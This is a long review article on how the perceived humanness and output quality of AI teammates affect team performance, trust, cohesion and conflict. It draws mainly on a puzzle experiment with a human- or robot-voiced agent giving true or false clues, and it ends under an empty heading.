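# How the Perceived Humanness and Output Quality of AI Teammates Affect Team Performance, Cohesion and Conflict

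## Measuring how human an AI teammate seems and how well a team works

An AI teammate is an AI agent with its own role in a group that includes at least one person and shares a goal. Researchers call such a group a human-AI team and often compare it with an all-human team doing the same task. A company that adds an AI agent to a team can make the agent seem more human, with a name, a pleasant voice and a conversational manner, or improve its work, so that its answers are right and useful more often, or do both. Researchers study which of these helps the team perform, which keeps its members on good terms, and how much damage a machine-like or error-prone agent does.

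Perceived humanness, which many authors call anthropomorphism, is how humanlike people judge an agent to be. Because it exists only in people's judgment, researchers measure it by asking them. Output quality is how correct and useful the agent's contributions are to the team's task, and researchers can often score it directly against an answer key. An agent can rate high on one and low on the other. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about humanness and autonomy. Paro, a companion robot shaped like a baby seal, may draw strong social responses despite having no autonomy, while a warehouse cart that plans where stock should go and steers around staff can be highly autonomous without anyone relating to it socially.

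Studies of human-AI teams use the word "team" for very different arrangements. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) searched three databases and sorted the 53 experimental papers they kept into five types of team. They excluded 111 papers that used the term only for the combined performance of a person and a system, with no further detail of the set-up. One experiment in this literature pairs a person with a face-recognition system to decide who may enter a building. In another, two people and an AI agent fly a photographic reconnaissance mission. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings from one such case apply to another, and one of the features they coded shows why. In "pooled" work, each member contributes without interacting with the others, while in "intensive" work everyone collaborates at once. An agent's manner probably matters a good deal more in intensive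 work.

### Form, behavior and label

Studies of "humanness" often vary different things under that one word. Human-like form is what people see or hear, such as a face, body or voice. Human-like behavior includes the agent's persona (the name, personality and style of speech that designers give it) and whether it responds to what someone has just said. The identity label is what people are told about the teammate, "human" or "AI", whether or not it is true. These features can vary separately. For example, an agent labeled "AI" can have no face and still chat like an old friend. If a study changes all three at once, a company cannot learn from it which one is worth paying for.

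In *Humanizing chatbots*, Eun Go and S. Shyam Sundar (2019) varied three cues independently. They recruited 141 people online to shop for a digital camera as a birthday present and ask a live chat for help. A message told each shopper that the other party was a person or a chatbot, and the chat showed either a human-like avatar or a plain speech bubble. In half the chats, the replies repeated part of what the shopper had written, which makes an exchange feel more like a dialogue. These responsive replies made up for the lack of a human-like avatar, and the label "human" led people to expect more responsiveness. The eight versions of the chat averaged fewer than 18 people each, so the finer comparisons are shaky. The shoppers were also customers rather than members of a team.

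People may like machines less than humans largely because machines look different. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled 146 studies in which people dealt one-to-one with either an agent or an equally capable human. They report differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two group averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People liked agents less than humans (g = −0.35). The gap was −0.54 in the 17 studies where the agent looked different from the human, and −0.06 in the 11 where the two looked alike, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Those 11 studies may also differ from the rest in other ways, because studies were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

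### Measuring whether a team holds together

Cohesion is how strongly members feel drawn to the team and its task. In *Individual Differences and Team Qualities to Measure in a Human-AI Teaming Testbed*, Asiala and McCarthy (2024) reviewed measures of cohesion and found little agreement among researchers on what it includes, though many divide it into task and social cohesion. They recommend a ten-item questionnaire by Carless and De Paola. Respondents rate their agreement with statements such as "Our team is united in trying to reach its goals for performance" for task cohesion and "Our team members rarely party together" for social cohesion, where agreement lowers the score. The second statement makes little sense for a software agent or for strangers who have just met in a laboratory. Experiments on AI teammates therefore tend to emphasize task cohesion or use their own items, so two studies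 that both report "cohesion" may have measured quite different things.

Team identification is how much a member sees the team as part of who they are. The same questionnaire has an item that comes close to measuring this, on whether the team is among the most important social groups in the respondent's life. For short experiments, a milder question works better, such as how much people thought of themselves as part of a group.

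Conflict is perceived disagreement in a team, and researchers distinguish three kinds. Task conflict concerns the work itself, as when two members favor different answers. Relationship conflict concerns people, and includes irritation, dislike and friction. Process conflict concerns who does what, for example whether the AI agent or a person should have the last word. The distinction matters for AI teammates because a wrong suggestion could start an argument about the answer without annoying anyone, or could annoy everyone. Measures of conflict and cohesion also overlap. Carless and De Paola count "Our team members have conflicting aspirations for the team's performance" as a (reversed) sign of task cohesion, so disagreement about goals directly lowers the cohesion score.

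Trustworthiness is a teammate's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Trust is the willingness, based on that perception, to be vulnerable to someone you cannot monitor. Questionnaires often mix the two, and some cover only ability, for instance by including a question about whether the respondent trusts the computer's information. Zhou and colleagues therefore separate the trust people report from the trust they act on, such as by relying on a partner when the outcome is uncertain. On both measures, people's trust in agents did not differ significantly from their trust in equally capable humans.

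Psychological safety is the belief that one can speak up in a team without being punished or embarrassed. Lyons and colleagues take the concept from research on human teams and suggest that a machine might increase psychological safety, because it does not judge people who guess or bring bad news. This conjecture seems to depend on members believing that no manager will read the agent's record of the conversation.

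Newer scales are designed specifically for AI teammates. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed one scale for how cooperative an agent seems and another for the sense of being a team with it. A typical item on the first is "I had the feeling that the agent could communicate its status to me." They tested the scales on 409 people in three studies, which used a cooperative card game, a language-model chatbot and a route planner for electric cars. They left the team scale out of the route-planner study because they think people cannot feel like a team with a system that has no noticeable agency.

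Researchers measure all of this less often than they measure results. In their review of 104 experiments and field studies, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) found that researchers studied performance most often, followed by trust.

Lyons and colleagues note that cohesion improves performance, and that better performance then promotes more cohesion. Neither is therefore a reliable measure of the other, and a correlation between them does not show which came first. Researchers can separate the two effects by creating cohesion experimentally. Asiala and McCarthy describe a 1988 experiment in which Zaccaro and Lowe had groups make paper-style "moon tents". They raised commitment to the task by offering extra credit to the most productive teams, and used training to make members feel close or distant. Committed teams made more tents. Closeness made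 no difference, but it had little chance to help because each person built tents alone.

Experiments with AI teammates have the same problem. If researchers randomly assign teams to a good or a bad agent, and the teams with the good agent both score higher and feel closer, the agent's quality caused both differences. But researchers cannot tell from these results alone whether closeness raised performance, performance raised closeness, or neither affected the other.

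### Rival predictions

The most optimistic prediction comes from the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory. Its proponents hold that people automatically apply social rules to machines, even when they know that machines don't warrant it. If so, a few cues should be enough for people to treat a computer as a teammate.

Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, ran an experiment with 56 undergraduates and a scripted, text-based program. Each student ranked twelve items by their value for surviving in a desert, exchanged comments on every item with a computer, and then ranked the items again. The program calculated its own ranking from the student's (an item the student put second went fifth), so it disagreed with every student to the same degree, and it made the same comments to all of them. Only the briefing differed between students. The researchers told half of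 them that they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer", and the rest that they were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". Independently of the team assignment, they told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and half that only their own work would count.

Expecting a shared evaluation made students feel more like a team with the computer (F = 12.46, p < 0.001), see themselves as more cooperative, rate its information as better and friendlier, and move their final rankings closer to the computer's (F = 10.80, p < 0.001). The F statistic compares the variation between conditions with the variation among people within them, and values around 1 or lower indicate no effect. The "blue team" label had no detectable effect, with F below 1 on all seven measures.

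Nass and colleagues concluded that a computer teammate has the same effects as a human one, but their design does not fully support this, because no student worked with a human teammate and the comparison relied on earlier research on people. The program's ranking was not based on expertise, so conformity here measures influence, not whether the pair's answer improved. The researchers varied neither how human the computer seemed nor how good its advice was. A shared stake in the outcome was enough to produce the effects, which gives the company a third option that costs almost nothing, besides making the AI seem more human or improving its advice.

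Researchers disagree about whether the social reflex still works. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated another founding experiment, in which people had rated a computer more kindly when they typed the rating on that computer than on a different one. The average ratings were 5.6 and 4.5 in the original, with 20 people, and 5.7 and 5.7 in the repeat, with 132. Heyselaar suspects that people treat only new technology socially. Age may also matter. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* found that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer showed the effect, while those aged 43 to 51 did. Others expect the reflex to survive with chatbots, and *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* gives two reasons, that chatbots are still new and that they give far richer social cues than a desktop computer. Heyselaar's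 experiment measured politeness to a computer rather than teaming up with one, so it did not retest the desert experiment.

Researchers studying human–robot teams made a much more pessimistic prediction in 2007. They argued that robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self that good human teammates have. A mental model here is a working picture of the task and the other members, and teammates who share one can anticipate each other without asking. Without these qualities, a robot may prove untrustworthy and people will reject it from the team. If so, a friendlier voice would not solve the problem. The premise is weak, though, because what robots could do in 2007 is a poor guide to an agent that can explain its plan and answer questions about it. Experiments can test whether people reject such an agent.

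Social identity theory instead attributes the problem to people, who draw part of their sense of self from the groups they belong to and favor fellow members over outsiders. An AI agent is plainly an outsider, so the identity label alone should weaken cohesion, however good the agent's work. Zhou and colleagues' results partly fit this prediction. People behaved less generously towards agents than towards equally capable humans (g = −0.65), for example by sharing less in games where one player decides how to split a sum. But people might also reasonably think that software has no use for money. The failure of the "blue team" label counts against the theory, since sharing a name with the computer did not lead people to treat it as part of the group. Nass and colleagues guessed that such labels work only where members also depend on one another.

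Another approach separates judgments of a teammate into warmth, or whether it means well, and competence, or whether it can deliver. Researchers first used these dimensions to study judgments of people, then extended them to automated agents. According to *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (2026), perceived humanlikeness reinforces both. One would expect human cues to affect mostly warmth and output quality mostly competence, and experiments on cohesion and trust when an AI joins a team vary warmth and competence separately. But perceived competence does not depend on performance alone. In Zhou and colleagues' pooled studies, people rated agents as less competent than humans (g = −0.46) even though the agents performed equally well.

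The last prediction is that human cues raise expectations, so an agent that falls short of them disappoints people more than a plainly mechanical one does. In Penn State's *Adding human touch to unchatty chatbots may lead to bigger letdown*, Sundar explained that a human-like avatar in the camera-shop study led people to expect a lively exchange, so a dull one disappointed them more than the same dullness from a speech bubble. Applied to teams, this means that humanness helps an agent that works well and hurts one that does not. To test this, researchers have to vary humanness and output quality in the same experiment, as in one that gives puzzle teams good or bad clues in a human or a robotic voice. Go and Sundar varied responsiveness, though, and a wrong answer may disappoint people differently from a stiff one.

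### Hidden people, false labels and newer agents

In the camera-shop experiment, a person wrote the replies in all eight conditions, including those where participants were told they were talking to a machine. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz experiment, because a hidden person plays the part of the AI. They have also done the reverse and passed off a program as a human. Wizard of Oz experiments let researchers study agents that nobody could yet build. They also help isolate the effect of the identity label, because if the same person types the same kind of reply under both labels, any difference in how participants react comes from the label.

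The drawback of the Wizard of Oz method is that the hidden person understands the situation as a person does, so the "AI" may respond more sensibly than any real system of its time. Scripted programs have the opposite problem, because they ignore what people tell them. Other studies involve no interaction and ask people to imagine an agent from a written description. Zhou and colleagues could check how much the method matters for one outcome, the rapport, empathy and similar qualities that people saw in their partner. People saw clearly less of these qualities in imagined agents than in imagined humans. When people interacted with their partner in real time, agents and humans came out about the same, whether a hidden person or a working system ran the agent. This gives mild support to the Wizard of Oz method and casts considerable doubt on written scenarios, although it rests on 17 studies.

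It is unclear whether older results apply to the language-model agents of 2025 and 2026. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the early experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules. Current chatbots adapt to the user and carry information between conversations. Zhou and colleagues' studies appeared between 2003 and 2024, so they include few recent agents. Participants have changed too. People who use a chatbot every day have expectations that volunteers in 2010 did not, and if Heyselaar is right about novelty, some of the old social effects will already have faded.

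Language models also make experiments harder to control. An experimenter who scripts an agent can keep its voice constant and introduce an error at a chosen moment. With a language model, perceived humanness and output quality tend to rise together, because fluent writing can make an answer seem both more human and more correct, and its errors are unplanned. Attig and colleagues partly solved this problem in their chatbot study. They built four versions on GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model, and had 182 people use each one to check encyclopedia articles for mistakes. One version did only that task, one also supplied sources, one simplified the text without being asked, and one failed to help with the facts while implying that it could correct spelling. This design lets researchers set a live agent's usefulness in advance, but no two participants have quite the same conversation.

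## Puzzle teams with a human or robotic voice giving good or bad clues

Recording an agent's lines in advance avoids this difficulty because every team hears the same words at the same moment. Westby, Radke and colleagues (2024) used this method in *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, giving teams an AI assistant that offered either true or false clues to a puzzle in either a human or a robotic voice. Because they varied clues and voice independently, they could estimate the effect of each and whether one changes the effect of the other.

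Westby and colleagues wanted to explain why three earlier experiments with robots had conflicting results. People had rated a faulty robot as more humanlike than a flawless one in one experiment, less humanlike in another, and no different in the third. The researchers suspected that the result depended on some other feature of the robot or the setting, and they chose to test the voice.

### The puzzle and the Puzzle Master

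The researchers recruited 69 people aged 18 to 34, mostly in a university setting, and formed 20 teams of three or four strangers. They scheduled four people for each session and went ahead if at least three came. They randomly assigned five teams to each of the four versions of the agent. Participants earned $20 an hour and, after an icebreaker, worked together over a video call on identical laptops.

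Teams worked on the Cursed Treasure Puzzle, which Jay Lorch and Michelle Teague designed for a 2005 Microsoft puzzle day for interns. Players see treasure chests containing gems and have to work out what triggers each curse. The octopus curse, for example, applies to a chest only if none of its gems touch. Teams had 40 minutes to find five such rules and then decode a secret word in two further steps. Westby and colleagues scored each team by how many of these seven milestones it reached. Only three of the 20 teams finished.

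The agent joined the call as a black screen with the name "AI Puzzle Master", and an experimenter introduced it as an AI assistant that could offer new perspectives and information. It gave six clues, in the same order and at the same times for every team. For example, the helpful agent correctly said that the octopus rule "relates to separation between the gems", while the unhelpful agent falsely said that it had to do with the gems' sizes. A female voice actor recorded the human voice, and a text-to-speech program with a female timbre but no human intonation produced the robotic one. Beforehand, the researchers played the robotic clips to 400 online workers under several descriptions, such as "a robot", "a computer" and "artificial intelligence", and the workers consistently recognized the voice as non-human.

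This experiment tests humanness only through the sound of the AI's voice, not through an identity label or humanlike behavior. Every team knew that the Puzzle Master was an AI, it had no face, and the wording of its clues did not depend on its voice. It also could not answer members' questions. Westby and colleagues concede that these were "not fully human–agent teams" because the agent followed a script, which they accepted to keep the comparison clean. The people collaborated closely with one another while the agent only contributed from the side, which left little opportunity for a pleasant manner to affect the team.

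### Milestones

The researchers used a regression to predict each team's score as a baseline plus one amount for helpful clues and another for a human voice. Helpful clues added 1.40 milestones to the predicted score after 30 minutes (standard error 0.52, p = 0.015). After 40 minutes they added 1.20 (standard error 0.70), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A human voice lowered the predicted score by 0.20 milestones at both times, a difference small enough to be easily explained by chance.

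Westby and colleagues think the advantage faded because teams learned to ignore a bad agent. Some teams had already worked out a curse when the agent offered a wrong rule for it, and others kept trying to apply clues that never fitted. Several of these teams then solved milestones quickly near the end. This explanation may be right, but the scores support it only weakly. The estimated advantage fell by just 0.20 milestones, and it stopped being statistically significant mainly because final scores varied more from team to team. The final estimate was a lead of 1.2 milestones, and the scores fit a lead of 2.4 as well as they fit no lead.

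Every team had an agent, so the 1.40-milestone gap is between teams given good advice and teams given misleading advice. The results don't show how much of it comes from good advice helping and how much from bad advice hurting. This matters to companies because their usual alternative to a good agent is no agent, and few would knowingly install one that gives false information every time it speaks.

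Westby and colleagues conclude that "voice type does not affect a team's performance", but 20 teams are too few to show that. The 95% interval for the effect of a human voice at 30 minutes runs from about −1.3 to +0.9 milestones. A human voice could have hurt a team nearly as much as true clues helped it, or helped it almost two thirds as much as they did. Teams varied so much that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 1.5 milestones or more, so it might well have missed either.

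The evidence on whether voice and clues interact is even weaker. Westby and colleagues had reason to expect bad clues to do more damage in a human voice, because people might take longer to stop believing them. The interaction was not significant (p = 0.713), and they dropped it from the model. In a design like this one, the standard error of an interaction is about twice that of the voice effect, so the interaction's confidence interval spans more than four of the seven milestones. They acknowledge that the performance analysis is underpowered. Their advice to perfect an agent's contributions before its voice is sensible, but it rests on the detectable effect of clues, and the study did not show that voice has no effect.

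### Trust and perceived intelligence

The questionnaire results are firmer, since all 69 people filled it in after the puzzle and their ratings differed sharply between good and bad agents. Participants rated six statements about trustworthiness, including "I trusted the Puzzle Master's clues" and "The Puzzle Master was competent", on a five-point scale, for a total between 6 and 30. Helpful clues raised the total by 15.64 points (standard error 1.53), about two thirds of the available range. When the clues were false, a human voice added 1.94 points (standard error 2.33). Even the top of the confidence interval, about 6.8, is less than half the effect of the clues. Helpful clues also raised ratings of the agent's intelligence by 6.52 points, while a human voice added a non-significant 2.41.

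This is less surprising than it sounds, because four of the six trust statements are in some way about the quality of the clues. After 40 minutes, people could tell a useful agent from a useless one, whatever its voice. Whether the voice affected their first impression is unknown, because Westby and colleagues did not ask about trust at the start. Based on earlier work on trust after errors, they had also expected people to trust an unhelpful agent more if it sounded human, but they did not find this.

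The journal version's list of confirmed hypotheses deserves little weight. In an earlier version, *Building Better Human-Agent Teams*, Westby, Radke and colleagues (2023) predicted that people would rate the agent with a human voice as more intelligent, and rejected the prediction. In the journal version, with the same data and the same coefficients, they predicted that voice would have no detectable effect on perceived intelligence, and accepted the prediction. They had already seen the result when they published this second prediction.

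### Perceived humanness

Voice did matter to how human the agent seemed, though in an unexpected way. Participants rated the Puzzle Master on five pairs of opposite words, such as "artificial" and "lifelike", and the researchers added the answers into a score for perceived humanness. They estimated the score with a regression that has an extra term for agents with both a human voice and helpful clues:

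perceived humanness = baseline + 3.53 (if helpful) + 2.53 (if human voice) − 4.88 (if both)

The robotic agent with true clues scored 3.53 points higher on perceived humanness than the robotic agent with false clues, and the human-sounding agent with false clues scored 2.53 points higher than that same agent. Adding these effects would put the human-sounding agent with true clues 6.06 points higher, but a negative interaction of 4.88 points left it only 1.18 points above the robotic agent with false clues.

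True clues raised the perceived humanness of the robotic agent by 3.53 points but lowered that of the human-sounding agent by 1.35 (from 2.53 to 1.18). A second scale, animacy, measures whether the agent seems alive and acts of its own accord. Compared with the unhelpful robotic agent, the helpful robotic agent scored 3.95 points higher on this scale, the unhelpful human-sounding agent 3.47 higher, and the helpful human-sounding agent 0.94 higher.

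Westby and colleagues explain this by violated expectations. They suggest that people have a script for how each kind of partner behaves, and that a partner who breaks the script seems less human. Because the puzzle was hard, people expected a human-sounding agent to struggle as they did, and one that knew all the answers seemed odd. They expected a robotic-sounding agent to be something like an oracle, so one that got things wrong broke that script.

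This explanation depends on what the participants expected, which nobody measured. It also needs a different expectation for each voice, and if those expectations were reversed, it would explain the opposite result equally well. Another explanation is that people interpret a false clue differently depending on who says it. A false clue may sound like a mistake or a trick in a human voice, but like a malfunction in a robotic one. The ratings are not enough to separate the two explanations.

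The published standard errors also allow a rough check on how certain the reversal is. The four groups contain different teams, so the standard error of the interaction (1.67) combines those of two separate comparisons, true against false clues in the robotic voice (1.19) and in the human voice. Squared standard errors add, so the standard error for the human voice is √(1.67² − 1.19²), or about 1.17. The drop of 1.35 points then has an interval of roughly −3.8 to +1.1, which includes zero. The same calculation for animacy gives a standard error of about 1.79, so the drop of 2.53 points is also indistinguishable from zero.

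The experiment shows that good clues made the robotic agent seem more human but did not do the same for the human-sounding one. It does not establish that good clues made the human-sounding agent seem less human. The four combinations of voice and clue quality accounted for only about 6% of the variation in people's ratings of how human the agent seemed.

These ratings do not support the prediction that human cues raise expectations and so make failure more disappointing. People rated the unhelpful agent slightly more intelligent and trustworthy when it sounded human than when it sounded robotic, though neither difference was significant. A voice may be too weak a cue to raise expectations much, especially when an experimenter has just told everyone that it belongs to an AI assistant.

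### What the teams said to each other

We can learn little from ratings of the agent about whether the people got along. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2026) argue that an AI agent changes how people talk and relate to one another even when they are not dealing with the agent. In their first study, people drafted replies to customer complaints with either a formal or a warm chatbot. The researchers report that the chatbot's vocabulary carried over into a later conversation between people, but a written test of people's ideas before and after the session showed no significant difference between the two chatbots (p = 0.442).

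Their second study, a puzzle experiment, almost certainly uses the same 20 teams as Westby and colleagues. The puzzle, clues and voices are the same, and the number of people, the share of women, and the mean and spread of ages match in all four conditions. Christoph Riedl is an author of both papers, yet the later one does not cite the earlier one. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence, even where their results agree.

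The detailed analysis of the conversations first appeared in an earlier version, *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams*, by Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl (2024). They transcribed the recordings and noted every word the members used for a curse or the gems. They then compared the conversation just before and just after each clue. They used the curses that the clue did not mention as a control, since talk about those should show any change that would have happened without the clue.

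Teams were 1.5 times as likely to discuss a curse right after the agent had brought it up, and this did not differ significantly among the four combinations of voice and clue quality. Teams also adopted the agent's wording, but this depended on its voice. Relative to the control terms, the share of mentions that used the agent's own term for a curse rose by about 15 percentage points with a human voice and true clues, 11 with a human voice and false clues, and 6 with a robotic voice and true clues. It did not rise with a robotic voice and false clues. The difference between voices was significant, but the difference between true and false clues was not.

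Adopting the agent's words was the only outcome in this experiment on which a human voice clearly had more effect than good content, and it is a modest one. Teams could follow an agent's advice without adopting its words. One team with the robotic, helpful agent trusted its clues but kept saying "heartbreak" for what the agent called the "quadruple bypass".

The words teams used for the gems themselves followed a different pattern, moving toward the agent's word after false clues and away from it after true ones. Zvelebilova and colleagues suggest that people busy checking a suspicious clue pay less attention to its incidental vocabulary. The finding is based on only two words, "gem" and "symbol", and the agent used only "gem".

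One team of three, for example, had the human-sounding, unhelpful agent. For the first fifteen minutes its members said "diamonds". After the first clue, at 15:07, they used "gem" in all eight of their next mentions, although the clue confused them. The second clue, five minutes later, contradicted a pattern they had begun to see. One member suggested that the clues were meant to mislead them, and another answered, "we have to trust the Puzzle Master". This disagreement about whether to believe the agent is a small instance of task conflict. The team did not finish the puzzle.

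These clock times also affect how to interpret the milestone result, because teams had probably heard only three of the six clues when Westby and colleagues counted milestones at 30 minutes. One team received the third clue at 24:34, and another received the fourth at 30:07. The gap of 1.40 milestones had opened within about a quarter of an hour of the first clue.

### The agent as an outsider

Riedl and colleagues write that exposure to an AI changes social cohesion, among other things, and their evidence from the puzzle teams is pronoun use. Someone who says "it" or "they" instead of naming a thing relies on the others to know what is meant, so frequent pronouns may indicate that a team shares an understanding. "We" also signals that the speaker sees the group as a unit. Zvelebilova and colleagues counted first- and third-person pronouns. Teams with the robotic, unhelpful agent used the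 most, 297 on average, and teams with the human-sounding, unhelpful agent used the fewest, 223. Both groups with a helpful agent fell in between. "We" was the most frequent pronoun among teams with the human-sounding, helpful agent and rare among teams with the human-sounding, unhelpful one.

The researchers also measured the members' shared mental models. Members rated six statements, such as "my team knows specific strategies for completing various tasks", and the researchers calculated how much the answers differed within each team. Members agreed most in teams with the robotic, unhelpful agent and least in teams with the human-sounding, unhelpful agent. Teams with a helpful agent were again in the middle.

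The table below compares these results with the ratings from Westby and colleagues. The first two columns of numbers show points above the robotic, unhelpful agent.

| Agent | Perceived humanness (Westby) | Trustworthiness (Westby) | Pronouns per team (Zvelebilova) | Change in use of the agent's terms for curses (Zvelebilova) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic, unhelpful | 0 | 0 | 297 | −1 point |
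| Robotic, helpful | +3.53 | +15.64 | 269 | +6 points |
| Human, unhelpful | +2.53 | +1.94 | 223 | +11 points |
| Human, helpful | +1.18 | +14.30 | 281 | +15 points |

The researchers explain the pattern with an "us vs. them" dynamic. When a team catches its agent giving false clues, the members want to exclude it. This is easy if the agent has a robotic voice, because it does not seem to belong, and having a common outsider brings the people closer together. An agent with a human voice is harder to treat as an outsider, so it remains part of the group, and the members become less sure of each other as well as of the agent. On this account, the agent that seems worst, with a robotic voice and bad clues, does the least harm to cohesion and may even help it.

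Participants' answers about team membership give the account some support. Overall, 77% of participants somewhat or strongly disagreed that the AI was part of their team, and 93% disagreed that it was a leader. In the group with the robotic, unhelpful agent, the reported figures were 93% and 96%. Social identity theory predicts this kind of exclusion, and the experiment adds the idea that exclusion can benefit the people who do the excluding.

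The ratings of perceived humanness only partly fit the explanation that how human an agent seems determines how easily people exclude it. Participants did rate the unhelpful agent as more human when it had a human voice, as this explanation requires. But they rated the helpful agent with a robotic voice as the most human, and teams with that agent were in the middle on both measures of closeness. If the explanation is right, it applies only when the agent is also unhelpful.

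### Weaknesses in the cohesion evidence

Each pronoun average comes from five teams. Zvelebilova and colleagues judged this too few for valid significance tests and presented the counts as descriptive, though they still call the lowest one "significantly" fewer. They also do not report the spread of counts within each group. As a rough guide to the role of chance, if the agent had no effect, the same unhelpful group would still rank highest and the other unhelpful group lowest one time in twelve.

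Pronoun counts are also an indirect measure of cohesion. They are totals rather than shares of the words spoken, so a talkative team scores high regardless of how its members feel about each other. A team that solved the puzzle early had less time to talk and would score low. Complaints about the agent also contain pronouns ("it's lying to us"), and a team with a bad agent has more to complain about. The first clue came about fifteen minutes into the task, so more than a third of the conversation took place before any team had reason to like or distrust its agent. Comparing pronoun use before and after that clue would have shown whether the groups differed from the start.

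The F and p values reported for the mental model result, F(3,65) = 5.5 and p = 0.041, do not match. With those degrees of freedom, an F of 5.5 corresponds to a p value of about 0.002, and a p value of 0.041 to an F of about 2.9. Adjusting for the grouping of participants into 20 teams would give a p value of about 0.007, which still does not match the reported value. At least one of the numbers must be wrong or come from a different calculation.

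A larger problem than the mismatch is that the test treats the 69 people as separate observations, although agreement is a property of the team and there were only 20 teams. The researchers also describe the result as an interaction between voice and clue quality, but a one-way analysis of four groups shows only that the groups are not all alike. The measure captures agreement about how well the team works, which is not quite the same as sharing an understanding of the puzzle, so three people who all think their team has no strategy would count as perfectly aligned.

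Zvelebilova and colleagues argue that their results on pronouns and mental models support each other. Across the 20 teams, those that used more pronouns tended to agree more, but the correlation is weak and not significant at any usual threshold (ρ = −0.363, p = 0.115). It is negative because a higher score on the mental model measure means less agreement.

The membership figures raise a smaller doubt. The group with the robotic, unhelpful agent had 17 people, so the reported 96% is impossible, since 16 of 17 is 94% and 17 of 17 is 100%. The error may be trivial, but these percentages are the only direct evidence that people excluded this agent more than the others. The researchers also give no separate figure for the group with the human-sounding, unhelpful agent, whose members supposedly could not push it out, although the account depends most on that group.

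It is also unclear how much the 77% has to do with AI. The Puzzle Master said six things in 40 minutes, ignored every question and had nothing at stake. Many people would probably not call a person who behaved that way a teammate. In the 1996 desert experiment, students felt like a team with a computer when they expected to be evaluated together with it, but the puzzle teams shared no evaluation with the Puzzle Master. An agent that does part of the work and responds to its teammates is harder to exclude because the team needs it, so a team that distrusts such an agent may not be able to unite against it as easily.

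The experiment also had no teams without an agent, which is the comparison this account needs most. The 297 pronouns could therefore mean that a common outsider brought people closer, or that teams normally use this many and the other three agents reduced the number. Only the first explanation supports the idea that a machine giving bad clues can unite a team.

If the account is right, a company should worry about giving a friendly human voice to an agent that still makes many mistakes, since its staff will find the agent harder to dismiss. Teams given false clues in a human voice should then score lower than teams given them in a robotic voice. Westby and colleagues predicted this difference and did not find it, but with five teams in each group, they could have detected only a very large one.

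## Conflict with strong and weak teammates, human and AI

Every team in the puzzle experiment had an AI in the same role, so the results cannot show whether a bad AI disrupts a team more than a bad human teammate would. Dennis, Lakhiwal and Sachdeva (2023) made that comparison in a laboratory experiment reported in *AI Agents as Team Members*. They varied whether a team member was a human or an AI, whether that member performed well or badly, and whether the other members performed well or badly. They compared how much conflict people perceived, how trustworthy they found the member, how satisfied they were with how the team worked, and how willing they were to work with the member.

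The paper's abstract gives the direction of each result but not the number of participants, the task, the questions used to measure conflict or the size of any difference. Where Dennis and colleagues report no difference between a human and an AI, there may have been none, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it.

### The eight conditions

The three choices produce eight conditions. The table lists them and shows which ones make up the two sides of each comparison.

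| Team member | Member's work | Others' work | Overall comparison | Conflict with a strong member | Conflict with a weak member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | strong | strong | human side | human side | – |
| Human | strong | weak | human side | human side | – |
| Human | weak | strong | human side | – | human side |
| Human | weak | weak | human side | – | human side |
| AI | strong | strong | AI side | AI side | – |
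| AI | strong | weak | AI side | AI side | – |
| AI | weak | strong | AI side | – | AI side |
| AI | weak | weak | AI side | – | AI side |

Across all four AI conditions and all four human ones, people rated AI members higher than human members on ability and integrity and lower on benevolence. Overall trustworthiness and willingness to work with the member did not differ. People were less satisfied with the team's process when one member was an AI.

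When a teammate performed well, people perceived less conflict with an AI than with a human. When a teammate performed badly, they perceived about the same amount of conflict with either. Each of these results is based on only half of the conditions.

The abstract does not compare conflict with weak and strong AI teammates, but its two conflict results together imply that poor work by an AI increases perceived conflict, unless poor work by a person reduces it. Perceived conflict is lower with a strong AI than with a strong human, but the same with a weak AI as with a weak human, so poor work raises conflict more for the AI. For example, if perceived conflict averaged 3.0 with a strong human, 2.5 with a strong AI and 4.0 with a weak teammate of either kind (these numbers are invented), poor work would raise it by 1.0 for the human and 1.5 for the AI.

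It is unclear how the AI appeared to participants. The keywords of Dennis and colleagues' paper include "digital human" and "virtual human", and its notes cite two companies, Soul Machines and Digital Domain, in connection with such figures. The AI may therefore have had a humanlike face. If so, the experiment compared a person with a fairly humanlike AI and provides little evidence about a plainly mechanical one. The paper also cites guides to vignette experiments, in which participants judge a described or filmed situation without taking part in it. If Dennis and colleagues used a vignette, the method may have lowered the AI's benevolence ratings, as it seems to have lowered ratings of rapport and empathy in Zhou and colleagues' pooled studies.

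### Why a strong AI might cause less conflict

People reported less conflict with strong AI members than with strong humans, but as much with weak AI members as with weak humans. This pattern counts against two possible explanations for the strong AI's advantage. One is that conflict questionnaires often ask about friction or personal dislike, and people may report little of either with an AI because the questions sound odd when asked about a machine. The other is that an AI causes less conflict because it never sulks or takes offense. Either should also have lowered the conflict scores for weak AI members.

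Deference fits the results better. If people expect software to be right, they will argue with it less, and they have no reason to start while it is right. When it is wrong, they have to object, and the AI's advantage disappears. Rivalry is another possible explanation, since a colleague who does excellent work can make others feel outclassed, and an AI may do so less. The AI's advantage would then probably depend on how well the others were doing, but Dennis and colleagues found no further interactions with performance, which counts somewhat against rivalry.

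If teams have less conflict with a strong AI because they defer to it, they also lose a check on its occasional mistakes. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) note in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, a review and theory of conflict between people and AI, that relationship and process conflict usually damage a team's performance, but task conflict can help human teams that manage it constructively.

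### High ability, low benevolence

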